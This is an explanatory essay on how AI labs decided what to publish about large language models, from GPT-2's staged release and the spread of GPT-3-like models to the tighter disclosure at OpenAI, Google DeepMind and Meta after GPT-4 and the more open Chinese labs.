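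Companies mostly followed OpenAI's lead. Hugging Face, a start-up that otherwise shared its work freely, said it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. AI21, an Israeli company, thought OpenAI was overestimating the danger but held back out of respect. Nvidia withheld the weights of the model it had trained with Megatron-LM, which an OpenAI employee attributed to fear of bad publicity. Early in 2020, Google and Microsoft also withheld the weights of large language models they had developed. Shevlane points out that companies can block a release through internal review and employ policy and public relations staff who worry about bad publicity. Universities have little power to stop their researchers from publishing.

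### The critics

Many researchers thought the announcement was a publicity stunt. OpenAI had briefed journalists before other scientists could try the model, and it was about to start raising private money. Shevlane notes that a lab can hardly call its model dangerous without also claiming a breakthrough, so the announcement sounded like boasting to academics who already felt that company labs took too much credit. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI's intentions were good but questioned whether "all the fanfare was warranted".

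Others objected on scientific grounds. Researchers could not check OpenAI's results on the full model or look for its flaws, and OpenAI's few partnerships did not make up for this. Zellers's group asked for access, but OpenAI offered them a demonstration version of a smaller model. It was useless for the research they planned, so they built Grover. The Brown students also began their replication because they could not get the model. OpenAI's restrictions therefore encouraged some of the replications that undermined its policy.

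Critics also doubted that GPT-2 was dangerous at all. Its record scores were small improvements on earlier ones, its text often wandered off topic, and a spammer could not control what it wrote. This objection has held up well. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) put the cost of training a similar model at about $20, and much larger models were by then free to download. Willison also quotes Clark, who had moved to Anthropic, admitting that people who forecast AI risks have a poor record of predicting when harms will arrive and how bad they will be.

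OpenAI's reply in 2019 applied even if GPT-2 was not very dangerous. Clark told MIT Technology Review that if the field ever built human-level AI, it would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create the first ones. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment but a weaker defence of how OpenAI presented it, since people who remember a false alarm may pay less attention to the next one.

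### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

Zellers, Salesforce and the Brown students argued that releasing a text generator makes people safer because defenders can study it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out when that is true.

Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not otherwise have discovered it independently or learned it from other attackers. The people who gain most are therefore skilled enough to apply a result but not to find it themselves. Who these people are depends on what a lab publishes. An original idea mostly helps strong research groups, code helps people with less skill, and weights help those who can't afford the training.

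Defenders gain under the same two conditions, but somebody also has to work on a defence, an effective one has to be possible, and it has to reach the people at risk at a tolerable cost. Whether publication does more good or harm depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more, and the stakes grow with the damage an attack could do. Shevlane and Dafoe look mainly at deliberate misuse and leave out the other benefits of open science, so a lab could conclude that a paper helps attackers more than defenders and still have good reasons to publish it.

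In computer security, which has long faced this problem, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually warns its maker first and publishes the details later. This tends to favour defenders because attackers could well have found the flaw themselves, the maker can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the problem completely, and automatic updates deliver it to millions of machines. OpenAI borrowed the term "responsible disclosure" from this practice. Critics of OpenAI also cited the practice, and one of the Brown students complained that software researchers often wait only about a month.

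In other fields the fix may be expensive or may not exist. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. A uranium centrifuge design helps a country build a bomb, but it doesn't help anyone build a shelter. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse is often similarly hard to fix, because AI imitates people and so exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which a software update can't change.

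Detection does not fully solve the problem. When the Grover team used their detector to filter Grover's output, the articles that got through were harder to detect until the team trained the detector on them too. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and that this will happen more often than with computer security research. They reasoned from general features of the two fields and did not measure harm.

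Applied to GPT-2, the framework leads to different conclusions about the paper and the weights. A government with its own AI researchers could have trained such a model from the paper, so the weights would have added little. A spammer or a small extremist group could have run the model but not trained it, so they needed the weights. Among defenders, a company such as Facebook could build its own models to practise detection on, but university researchers found that harder. Much of the remaining defence was warning the public, which OpenAI could do without releasing anything. On balance this weakly favours a delay, since both the likely harm and the time gained were small.

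OpenAI and its critics disagreed about whether a lab should consider what others will publish anyway. The Brown students thought it should, because their own work showed that withholding could not last. Shevlane and Dafoe think it should not, because if every group reasons that somebody else will publish, everybody publishes. They ask researchers to choose the rule they would want the whole field to follow. That makes sense if the field can follow a rule. In 2019 most companies did, but one company and two students did not, and that was enough to end the delay.

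OpenAI initially withheld GPT-2's full weights, but this did little to slow the spread of ideas between labs, because it still published a paper that rival companies had the skill and money to use. Those companies could train their own large models and withhold the weights, as several did.

### What became of the norm

In March 2019, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include the big AI companies, hosted a dinner for researchers and managers. They discussed whether companies should check papers for malicious uses before publication, but did not agree. OpenAI and the Partnership then started a joint project, which led to six recommendations in 2021. The Partnership asked researchers to discuss the possible harms of their work openly, research managers to consider those harms early and praise staff who pointed them out, and conferences to consider them in peer review.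 It did not set a rule for when a lab should hold back a model.

Conferences moved in the same direction. In 2020, NeurIPS required every submitted paper to include a statement of its broader impact, including possible harms. The next year it replaced the statement with a checklist that asked whether the researchers had discussed negative effects. These rules changed what researchers wrote in their papers, but they still released the method, and often the code, on the same day as the paper.

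Staged release remained an occasional practice. OpenAI used it again in 2021 for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The company had worried that CLIP would be used for surveillance, and was surprised when outsiders used it to steer image generators. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors would not fear losing access after an unflattering report. Leaks can also cut a staged release short. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before a planned release of the weights, and somebody leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

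OpenAI had already taken a different route with its main language models, offering GPT-3 through a paid API in June 2020 without releasing the weights. It said that the income would pay for research, that the model was too large for most customers to run themselves, and that the company could cut off anyone who misused it. One member of OpenAI's policy team told Shevlane that adapting a finished model costs almost nothing compared with training it, so a lab that uploads the weights gives up its only chance to influence how people use them.

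Both safety and profit favored offering GPT-3 through an API, and it's hard to tell how much each contributed to the decision. Releasing GPT-3 as a free download, as OpenAI eventually did with GPT-2, would have left the company with little to sell, and Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in July 2019, would expect a return. But the API also avoided a weakness of staged release, whose final step can't be undone. And GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, far too many for a student to train on borrowed chips.

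OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights, but in May 2020 it published a long paper that gave the architecture, the sizes of eight versions of the model, the mixture of training data and many of the training settings. A company with enough money could use the paper to build a competing model.

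## How long did rivals take to match GPT-3, and how much did its paper help them?

GPT-3 took far longer to copy than GPT-2, even though OpenAI described GPT-3's method at length. Ben Cottier, then a fellow at the think tank Rethink Priorities, spent about 500 hours in 2022 working out who matched GPT-3, when, and with what help. The resulting series of Rethink Priorities posts, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, is the most detailed study of how a single AI capability spread.

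Cottier counted a model as GPT-3-like if it learned to predict the next piece of text, used all its parameters for every token, and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. It also needed enough training data to roughly follow the scaling laws. Compute is a proxy for ability here because developers report different tests, and some of the models write mainly Chinese or Korean. The proxy is imperfect because a team can waste compute.

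Cottier studied nine models closely, including GPT-3. Seven met the definition. The other two, PanGu-α from Huawei and its Chinese partners and GPT-NeoX-20B from the volunteer group EleutherAI, appeared to be attempts that fell short. Cottier drew on papers, code, project logs and about 30 experts, some 17 of whom had worked on large language models. Developers of only three of the nine models provided information directly, so many figures are Cottier's estimates. According to a note in Cottier's database, the database is incomplete and its sources are not always the most reliable.

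### Seven months for DeepMind, 23 for Meta

DeepMind was the quickest to produce a better model, training Gopher in November and December 2020, about seven months after the GPT-3 paper. But it had a head start. Geoffrey Irving, who moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, told Cottier that the team began scaling up its language models soon afterwards, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Google had at least as much computing power but took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with PaLM, and Cottier thinks this was because it was paying less attention to scaling.

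Outsiders waited 23 months for the weights of a model similar to GPT-3. In May 2022 Meta published *OPT* (2022), which describes models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Meta's researchers complained that companies offering large models through APIs withheld the full weights, which made the models hard to study. Meta shared the largest version, OPT-175B, with researchers who applied for it, and called its performance comparable to GPT-3's.

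OPT-175B was the first replication of GPT-3 that Cottier judged successful. To pass, a team had to train a model of the same architecture from scratch and come within two percentage points of the original on the same benchmarks. OPT-175B only just passed, averaging about 2% worse on 14 of them. Users complained that it was much worse in practice, and in January 2023 Cottier added a correction that it was very likely significantly less capable than GPT-3. If OPT-175B doesn't count, nobody had openly replicated GPT-3 by the end of 2022, and replication took at least 23 months.

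Between GPT-3 and OPT-175B, companies trained nine other models that met Cottier's definition, and none was a copy of GPT-3. A team that can afford to rebuild GPT-3 can usually afford to try something better, and a new result attracts more attention than a reproduction. DeepMind and Google built larger models, AI21 used a larger token vocabulary, and the South Korean company Naver built a Korean-language model. All of this was incremental research, and none of the nine models' weights were made widely available.

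OPT-175B changed how most people got access to a model like GPT-3. Cottier estimated that about 1,000 researchers were eligible for its weights (90% confidence interval 200 to 3,000), compared with a total of 73 people on the core development teams whose size Cottier could estimate. In July 2022 BigScience, a collaboration led by Hugging Face, released BLOOM, a similar model that anyone could download. Open publication then overtook incremental research as the main route to the weights, but it mostly helped people who wanted to use or study a model, as the leading labs already had better ones.

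### What the developers disclosed

The table lists the nine models in the order in which their developers announced them.

| Model | Developer | Architecture and hyperparameters | Training data | Training code | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | Published | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld, API access |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | Published | Withheld | Released | Withheld at full size |
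| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 | Published | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld, API access |
| Gopher | DeepMind | Published | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | Published | Released | Released | Released |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | Published | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| PaLM | Google | Published | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| OPT-175B | Meta | Published | Partly public | Released | On application |
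| BLOOM | BigScience | Published | Partly public | Released | Released |

Even companies that withheld everything else published their architecture and hyperparameters. Cottier argues that they did so because these details make a result credible, and credible results help a lab recruit.

The details in the GPT-3 paper were useful to rivals but not decisive. Cottier estimates that knowing GPT-3's hyperparameters saved about 8% of the compute needed to replicate it (range 1% to 20%), which would be worth roughly $440,000 to Meta. EleutherAI could not afford to search for its own hyperparameters and started from OpenAI's, which probably saved it a few weeks. Published training code would have saved EleutherAI about two months but Meta only about two weeks, because Meta had more engineers who could write their own.

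DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computers. In Cottier's view, before GPT-3 they lacked the knowledge that such a model would be so useful and that the gains from scaling were so predictable. OpenAI withheld the code and weights, but that did not stop its rivals from learning this.

### How much sooner did rivals move?

To estimate how much GPT-3 sped up its rivals, Cottier first asked when a model of its size would otherwise have appeared. The average trend in training compute pointed to a date 25 months later. The upper range of the trend, where the largest training runs sit, pointed to only two months later. A researcher at an AI safety lab guessed about a year. Cottier gave these answers weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

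0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

Cottier then lowered the estimate of the effect on DeepMind and Google to six months, with a range of one to 18 months. Interest in large language models had been growing at both companies since 2018, and Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, found GPT-3 impressive but not surprising. The two-month figure, which carries half the weight, comes from reading a chart by eye. Six months is a reasonable guess, but the evidence would also fit two months or a year.

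The paper may not account for all of those months. OpenAI published it without the usual blog post and wrote it to avoid hype, and for about seven weeks few people searched for GPT-3 on Google. Interest surged in mid-July 2020, when early users of the API posted examples of GPT-3 writing working software. The API thus publicized what the model could do, even though it kept the weights secret. Cottier could not separate the effects of the paper, this publicity, and whatever rivals had heard privately.

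### Chips first, then people

Cottier concluded that access to compute held followers back most. OpenAI's final training run for GPT-3 cost an estimated $12 million, and the whole project used about $49 million of compute. For OPT-175B, the estimates are $1.7 million for the final run and $6 million for the project. Most of the saving came from newer Nvidia chips, which could be up to six times as efficient for this work. Across the projects, compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries, and collecting the raw text cost even less than salaries.

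Skilled people, especially engineers who could run training across hundreds of chips, came second. Cottier thought a core team needed at least two years of combined experience with billion-parameter models. Skill can replace some of the money, and Cottier's formula shows how much:

B = K × Q × P × D / U

B is the compute budget, Q the FLOP in the final run and P the rental price per FLOP. K allows for tests and failed runs, D is the discount for owning chips or renting them long-term, and U is the share of the chips' maximum speed that the team achieves. At 2022 prices, GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP would cost about $816,000 if a team paid full price, ran its chips at maximum speed and had no tests or failed runs.

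A leading lab might use twice the compute of the final run (K = 2), reach half the chips' maximum speed (U = 0.5) and own its hardware (D = 0.3), for a total of about $1 million. A less experienced team that used five times the compute of the final run (K = 5), reached 30% of maximum speed (U = 0.3) and rented at a one-year discount (D = 0.63) would pay about $8.6 million. The difference in skill raises the cost about fourfold, and the difference in hardware prices roughly doubles it. Cottier was 70% confident that the model's broad implications were accurate.

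These barriers kept the field small. Cottier found 13 GPT-3-like models, including GPT-3 itself, by September 2022, and was 85% confident that every publicly known one came from a company that had more than $10 million and did serious machine-learning research, or from a partnership with such a company.

### What helped the followers

Cottier judged that publicity about GPT-3 sped up followers most, ahead of donated compute and open software. The cloud company CoreWeave gave EleutherAI free use of its GPUs to test them and learn what customers would need. French research agencies gave BigScience about €3 million worth of time on a national supercomputer. Donations like these helped smaller groups approach what OpenAI had done in 2020, but not catch up with the leaders.

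Meta, AI21, EleutherAI and BigScience also benefited from using Megatron-LM, Nvidia's code for splitting a Transformer across many GPUs. OpenAI had not released the equivalent tools it used for GPT-3, but in 2021 researchers at Nvidia and elsewhere published a way to combine several methods of splitting a model across thousands of chips.

In what Cottier calls a diffusion cascade, a company keeps its model secret, but other groups publish tools, datasets, smaller models and method details until somebody can build an equivalent. Meta, for example, trained OPT-175B partly on text from the Pile, a dataset that EleutherAI had assembled for its own project. No single release was enough to reproduce GPT-3, and OpenAI could not have prevented most of them.

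### Did delaying the papers slow anyone down?

OpenAI and DeepMind both delayed publishing a finished model. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier than it did, and DeepMind the Gopher paper nine months earlier. The GPT-3 estimate assumes that training ended in October 2019 and that testing and writing took three months, and Cottier had little confidence in either figure. The Gopher dates are firmer, since DeepMind published its paper in December 2021, a year after training.

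Fear of misuse and of faster AI progress seems to have been part of the reason for the delays. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the company had delayed the GPT-3 paper partly because of the risks of advanced AI. The employee added that a few months hardly counted, and that the wait was stressful because a rival might publish first. Irving said DeepMind withheld Gopher's weights, data and code to limit the spread of things that could cause harm without further alignment. Cottier supposes that DeepMind delayed the Gopher paper for the same reason.

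Cottier thinks both delays probably slowed other developers significantly, but did not calculate by how much. The GPT-3 delay could have held rivals back by up to four months if they were waiting for proof that scaling worked, though they had some evidence from the scaling laws OpenAI published in January 2020. Meta's work on OPT-175B took about 78 days and ended in January 2022, so Meta had probably made its main design choices before DeepMind's Gopher paper appeared. A paper in March 2021 could have informed those choices, but it is impossible to say whether Meta would have done anything differently.

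### How far nine cases go

EleutherAI is the hardest case to interpret. Its founders set out to replicate GPT-3 but stopped at 20 billion parameters, which Cottier attributes to a shortage of GPUs. Sid Black, who did most of the work, estimated a 40–50% chance that the team had the necessary skill. Cottier found that optimistic but still thought there was a more than 20% chance that more compute would have been enough.

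EleutherAI may also have chosen not to go further, in which case its record is weak evidence of what volunteers can do. This seems unlikely up to February 2022, since a group founded to copy GPT-3 had good reason to accept more chips. It is more plausible for the months that followed. DeepMind's scaling rule, published that March, cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 to about a third, and by December Cottier thought EleutherAI capable of matching it. But OPT-175B and BLOOM were available by then, so another copy would have added little.

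The study also misses models that companies never announced. Anthropic, which people from the GPT-3 team helped found in 2021, is not among the 13 but may well have had such a model.

GPT-3 may also have been unusually slow to spread. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion only months after OpenAI announced its image generator DALL-E 2. Cottier attributes much of the difference to cost, since Stable Diffusion took about a sixth as much compute to train as GPT-3 and was trained on newer chips. So the finding that compute was the main barrier applies to models that are expensive for their time.

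### The forecasts

Cottier gave a 70% chance that publication decisions at Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would become more closed on average than in the previous three years, as the commercial and safety reasons for secrecy grew. About three months after the study came out, OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size or training method. Lecture slides from Politecnico di Torino (2024) give GPT-3's parameter count but note only that OpenAI no longer provides information on GPT-4. Cottier predicted the direction correctly, but OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 also broke the most consistent pattern in the study, which was that the developers of all nine models had published the architecture and hyperparameters.

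Cottier was 65% confident that Google would release fewer of its best language models. Google did keep the weights of its main Gemini models private, though it released smaller models called Gemma. The forecast was fairly easy, since Google had already withheld PaLM and an earlier model, LaMDA.

Cottier also expected other developers to keep responding to this secrecy with open releases for at least five years, and gave a 70% chance that at least one of them would stay within a year of the frontier. Four years later this has held up, with open-weight models some months behind the best closed ones. Cottier named Meta as a likely candidate, but Chinese companies now release the strongest open-weight models.

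As of late 2022, Cottier knew of no leak or theft of a GPT-3-like model, but expected theft to become more tempting as models improved. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, much as it had with OPT-175B. Within about a week, somebody had posted the weights online for anyone to download.

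## How did disclosure shrink after GPT-4 in 2023?

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT had shown how many people wanted to use a language model. Like GPT-3, it came with a long technical document. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI described GPT-4 as a Transformer-style model trained to predict the next token on public and licensed data, then adjusted using human feedback. The company gave no further details about the architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset or training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of models like GPT-4.

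Most of the document covers what the model could do. On a simulated bar exam, for example, GPT-4 scored in the top tenth of test takers, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom tenth. The one section about training deals with scaling. OpenAI had trained smaller models in the same way as GPT-4, with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute, and fitted this curve to their results:

L(C) = aC^b + c

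where L is the loss, C is the training compute and c is the floor, as in DeepMind's formula. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the final loss, and the prediction was very accurate.

In 2020 OpenAI published its scaling laws with the fitted constants. The GPT-4 Technical Report omitted the constants from its scaling curve, measured compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's own, and tested the models on OpenAI's private code. Rivals could learn that smooth scaling still held for the largest models, which was useful to know before paying to train one, but they could not work out how large GPT-4 was or compare their own models with the curve.

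### OpenAI's reasons

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, defended the decision the next day in an interview with The Verge, reported in Vincent's *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*. He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to make, and that many other companies wanted to do the same. He said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but he expected that to change as models became more capable of harm. Asked why OpenAI had once shared more, he answered, "Flat out, we were wrong."

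Six weeks later an interviewer at Stanford asked whether safety or the need for money from Microsoft and others had driven the change. In Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), Sutskever replied that current models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the reason, and that the field was in a competitive phase. He thought safety would become the main reason once a model could, for instance, set up a biological laboratory by itself, including doing the paperwork and hiring the technicians. He also gave the main argument for openness, that it stops a few companies from holding all the power.

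The report listed the two reasons side by side, but OpenAI's chief scientist twice put competition first. The company may also have had a legal reason. Developers train language models on text from the web, much of it under copyright, and artists and the photo agency Getty Images were already suing the makers of image generators. Sutskever told Vincent that OpenAI kept its data private for much the same reason as its parameter count, because "training data is technology". He did not answer when asked whether the data included pirated material.

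Critics argued that the secrecy made GPT-4 less safe. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI said that users can't predict where a model will fail if they don't know what data it has seen, and compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car that might never have trained in snow. William Falcon, who created a popular training toolkit, asked how outside researchers could propose fixes for a model they could not examine. Sutskever accepted that wider study would teach people more about the models, and pointed out that OpenAI gave some academic institutions access.

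OpenAI's later documents revealed even less about how it built its models. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) traces the change from one large research paper for GPT-3 to a scattered mix of launch posts, model pages and system cards, which describe a model's risks and safety tests. A partial exception came in August 2025, when OpenAI released two smaller models called gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It published their architecture and said that the larger one had needed 2.1 million hours of GPU time to train, but it kept the training data private.

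### Google's waiting periods

Google tightened its publication rules a month before GPT-4 came out. In February 2023 Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers, according to a Washington Post report excerpted by Slashdot (2023). From then on, Google would publish AI research only after it had a chance to use the findings in its own products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. Google also introduced new performance measures to get ideas from papers into products faster.

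OpenAI had built GPT on Google's published work, as Dean said, but Google had also built on OpenAI's. Google had the Transformer for five years before ChatGPT without turning it into a comparable product. Launching products faster addressed that failure more directly than publishing fewer papers did.

Google's own reports became less open within about a year. In April 2022, the company described PaLM in detail, including its 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens. In May 2023, it wrote that the largest version of PaLM 2 was significantly smaller than PaLM but had used more training compute, and it withheld the exact size and architecture. It still published a scaling result, but this revealed little because it only confirmed a rule DeepMind had already published.

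In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had further restricted publication. Seven current and former scientists told the newspaper that stricter vetting and more bureaucracy had made it harder to publish, and that the company wanted to protect its lead, as reported in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Generative AI papers that the company considered "strategic" had to wait six months before publication. One current researcher said they could not imagine DeepMind publishing the Transformer papers for general use now.

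The scientists also described papers that DeepMind held back for the sake of appearances. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, some showed Google's models performing worse than others, and some exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. One employee told the Financial Times that DeepMind had blocked a paper about flaws in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security flaws and said it publishes them after giving the affected company time to fix the problems.

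DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. DeepMind confirmed that the rules had changed but did not say how. The six-month embargo may not have changed much for its largest models, since Cottier estimates that DeepMind had already held back the Gopher paper for nine months in 2021. The embargo probably mattered more for individual techniques, which researchers had been used to publishing as soon as a conference accepted them.

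Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something like AlphaFold so readily under its 2025 publication rules. DeepMind published the code for AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with the paper in 2021. It withheld the code when it published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, and hundreds of scientists complained. That November, it released the code and made the weights available on request for academic use. DeepMind had begun to hold back scientific tools before the 2025 rules became public, and by then it had a sister company that used AlphaFold to develop drugs.

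If publishing was as important to hiring as people in the labs used to believe, the tighter rules should have hurt recruitment. The British data company Zeki found that DeepMind made 49% of hires in research and advanced engineering across Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but 18.6% three years later. In spring 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 people worldwide for each one who left, but in summer 2026 it hired about two. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that the decline had coincided with the tighter publication rules.

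Other labs' hiring figures make it doubtful that publication rules were the main reason staff left DeepMind. Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, although it holds back its capabilities findings for competitive reasons, according to Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation*. Meta, which had released more than any other big American lab, hired only three for each one who left in 2025. DeepMind staff gave Nolan other reasons, including rivals' cash offers, shares in companies that had not yet gone public, and frustration with Google's position in the race. One former engineer said that people who had joined a research lab before 2023 were suddenly asked to build products. Publication rules were part of that larger change, and the data can't separate their effect from the rest.

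### Meta changes course twice

Meta began 2023 by sharing more than its rivals. When it released LLaMA in February, Meta (2023) explained that few researchers could afford to train or run large models, which was holding back work on problems such as bias and false information. To prevent misuse, it banned commercial use and vetted applicants, but a link to the leaked weights soon appeared on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop noted that a user asked Meta to add the link to LLaMA's project page. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted the model, as *Runaway LLaMA* recounts, but by then it could not get the weights back.

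In July 2023 Meta stopped screening people and let anyone download Llama 2, including most businesses. The licence required any organisation with more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release to ask Meta for permission (Fortune, 2023), a threshold that only a few of the largest technology companies met. This kept Meta's biggest competitors from using its work for free, while thousands of smaller firms could build on it.

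Meta was most open in July 2024, when it released Llama 3.1. Its paper on the largest version reported 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion training tokens and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, and described how the team had filtered its data. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in a letter that Meta could be this open because, unlike OpenAI, it did not make its money by selling access to models.

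A year later, Zuckerberg's position had shifted. In *Personal Superintelligence*, published on 30 July 2025, he wrote that AI far beyond human ability would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, read this as a sign that the company might scale back its open releases. Meta also made internal review stricter at FAIR, the lab Yann LeCun founded, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*. LeCun considered resigning that September, partly because Meta had appointed someone else as chief scientist of its new superintelligence group, and he left soon after.

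In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights. At first it offered API access only to selected partners, which made the model more closed than its rivals' commercial models, as Fortune (2026) pointed out. Meta wanted models it could charge for, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*. This removed the reason Zuckerberg had given in 2024 for why Meta could release everything.

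On 10 August 2026, Meta partly returned to open models. It released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough to run on a laptop, and said it would open a version of its most advanced model, Muse Spark 1.2, in the coming weeks. Zuckerberg wrote in an essay that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. He also argued that America needed open models to compete with those of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot (Nolan, 2026, *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*). Users can download and change Muse Glimmer, but Meta has not released everything used to make it.

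Safety alone can't explain these changes. Meta's models were more capable in August 2026 than in July 2025, so if Meta had withheld weights because of what its models could do, it should have become more cautious. Instead it became more open while trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Matt Lane of the campaign group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg that open models matter but said that only Meta would gain if everybody used Meta's, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026). Meta did add one safeguard by giving its independent board the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether each release meets them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

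### The Chinese labs

The Chinese company DeepSeek published far more about its models than the leading American labs did. In December 2024 it released the weights of DeepSeek-V3 with a report on how it had trained the model. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The final run took 2.788 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek estimated the cost at about $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, and said this excluded its earlier research and experiments.

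Outsiders can use these numbers to check one another. At about six operations per token for each parameter in use, the training compute was roughly

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or ten times as much as GPT-3. Dividing by the GPU time gives about 330 trillion operations a second for each chip, which is well within what the Nvidia chips could do, so the report is at least consistent. Nobody can do this calculation for GPT-4.

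In January 2025 DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in the same way, with the weights and a paper on the method. It did not release the training data for either model. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had explained the policy in 2024, telling the Chinese outlet 36Kr that secrecy gives only a short-lived advantage when a technology is changing fast, that a company's lasting strength is its team, and that publishing attracts talent. Google's researchers had given similar reasons for publishing in the 2010s.

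Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 23 October 2026 and the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the model led the open-weight models on a widely used index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Moonshot can't cut off people who misuse a model they have already downloaded, so it removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one was still a much better tool for attackers.

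Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026 without releasing its weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (November 2026). Alibaba had also withheld the weights of earlier Max models, which it sells through its cloud business, while releasing dozens of smaller Qwen models for anyone to download. Google makes a similar split between its open Gemma models and its private Gemini ones.

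The table shows what six developers' reports disclosed, in order of publication.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Training tokens | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | Withheld |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | Withheld |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | May 2023 | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
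| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | Released |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | Released |

Before 2023, OpenAI and Google described their models but withheld the weights. Afterwards they withheld the descriptions too, while the companies that released weights kept publishing basic numbers about their models.

### Was it competition or safety?

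The terms of a rule are often better evidence of its purpose than the company's stated reasons. Google's 2023 rule let researchers publish a finding once the company had had a chance to use it. Putting a dangerous finding into a product would not make it less dangerous, so the rule makes sense only as a way to protect Google's lead. DeepMind's six-month embargo seems to have a similar purpose. It could help safety if somebody spent those months preparing defences, as software makers do, but none of the scientists' accounts mention that.

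Safety is a better reason for withholding weights than for withholding methods. David Evan Harris, a Berkeley researcher quoted by Albergotti, warns that skilled attackers can download an open model, disable its safety features and adapt it for many kinds of abuse. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, secrecy about methods does little to stop such attackers, because most of them can't pay for a huge training run anyway, but it does a lot to slow competitors with the money for one.

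An indirect safety argument for hiding methods is that helping rivals speeds up a race in which every lab has less time to be careful. OpenAI asked forecasters how the launch of GPT-4 might speed up the race, and described the exercise in the system card that came with its report. The forecasters expected a later and quieter launch to reduce the effect. But companies also have commercial reasons for the same secrecy, so outsiders can't tell from the secrecy alone which motive persuaded a company.

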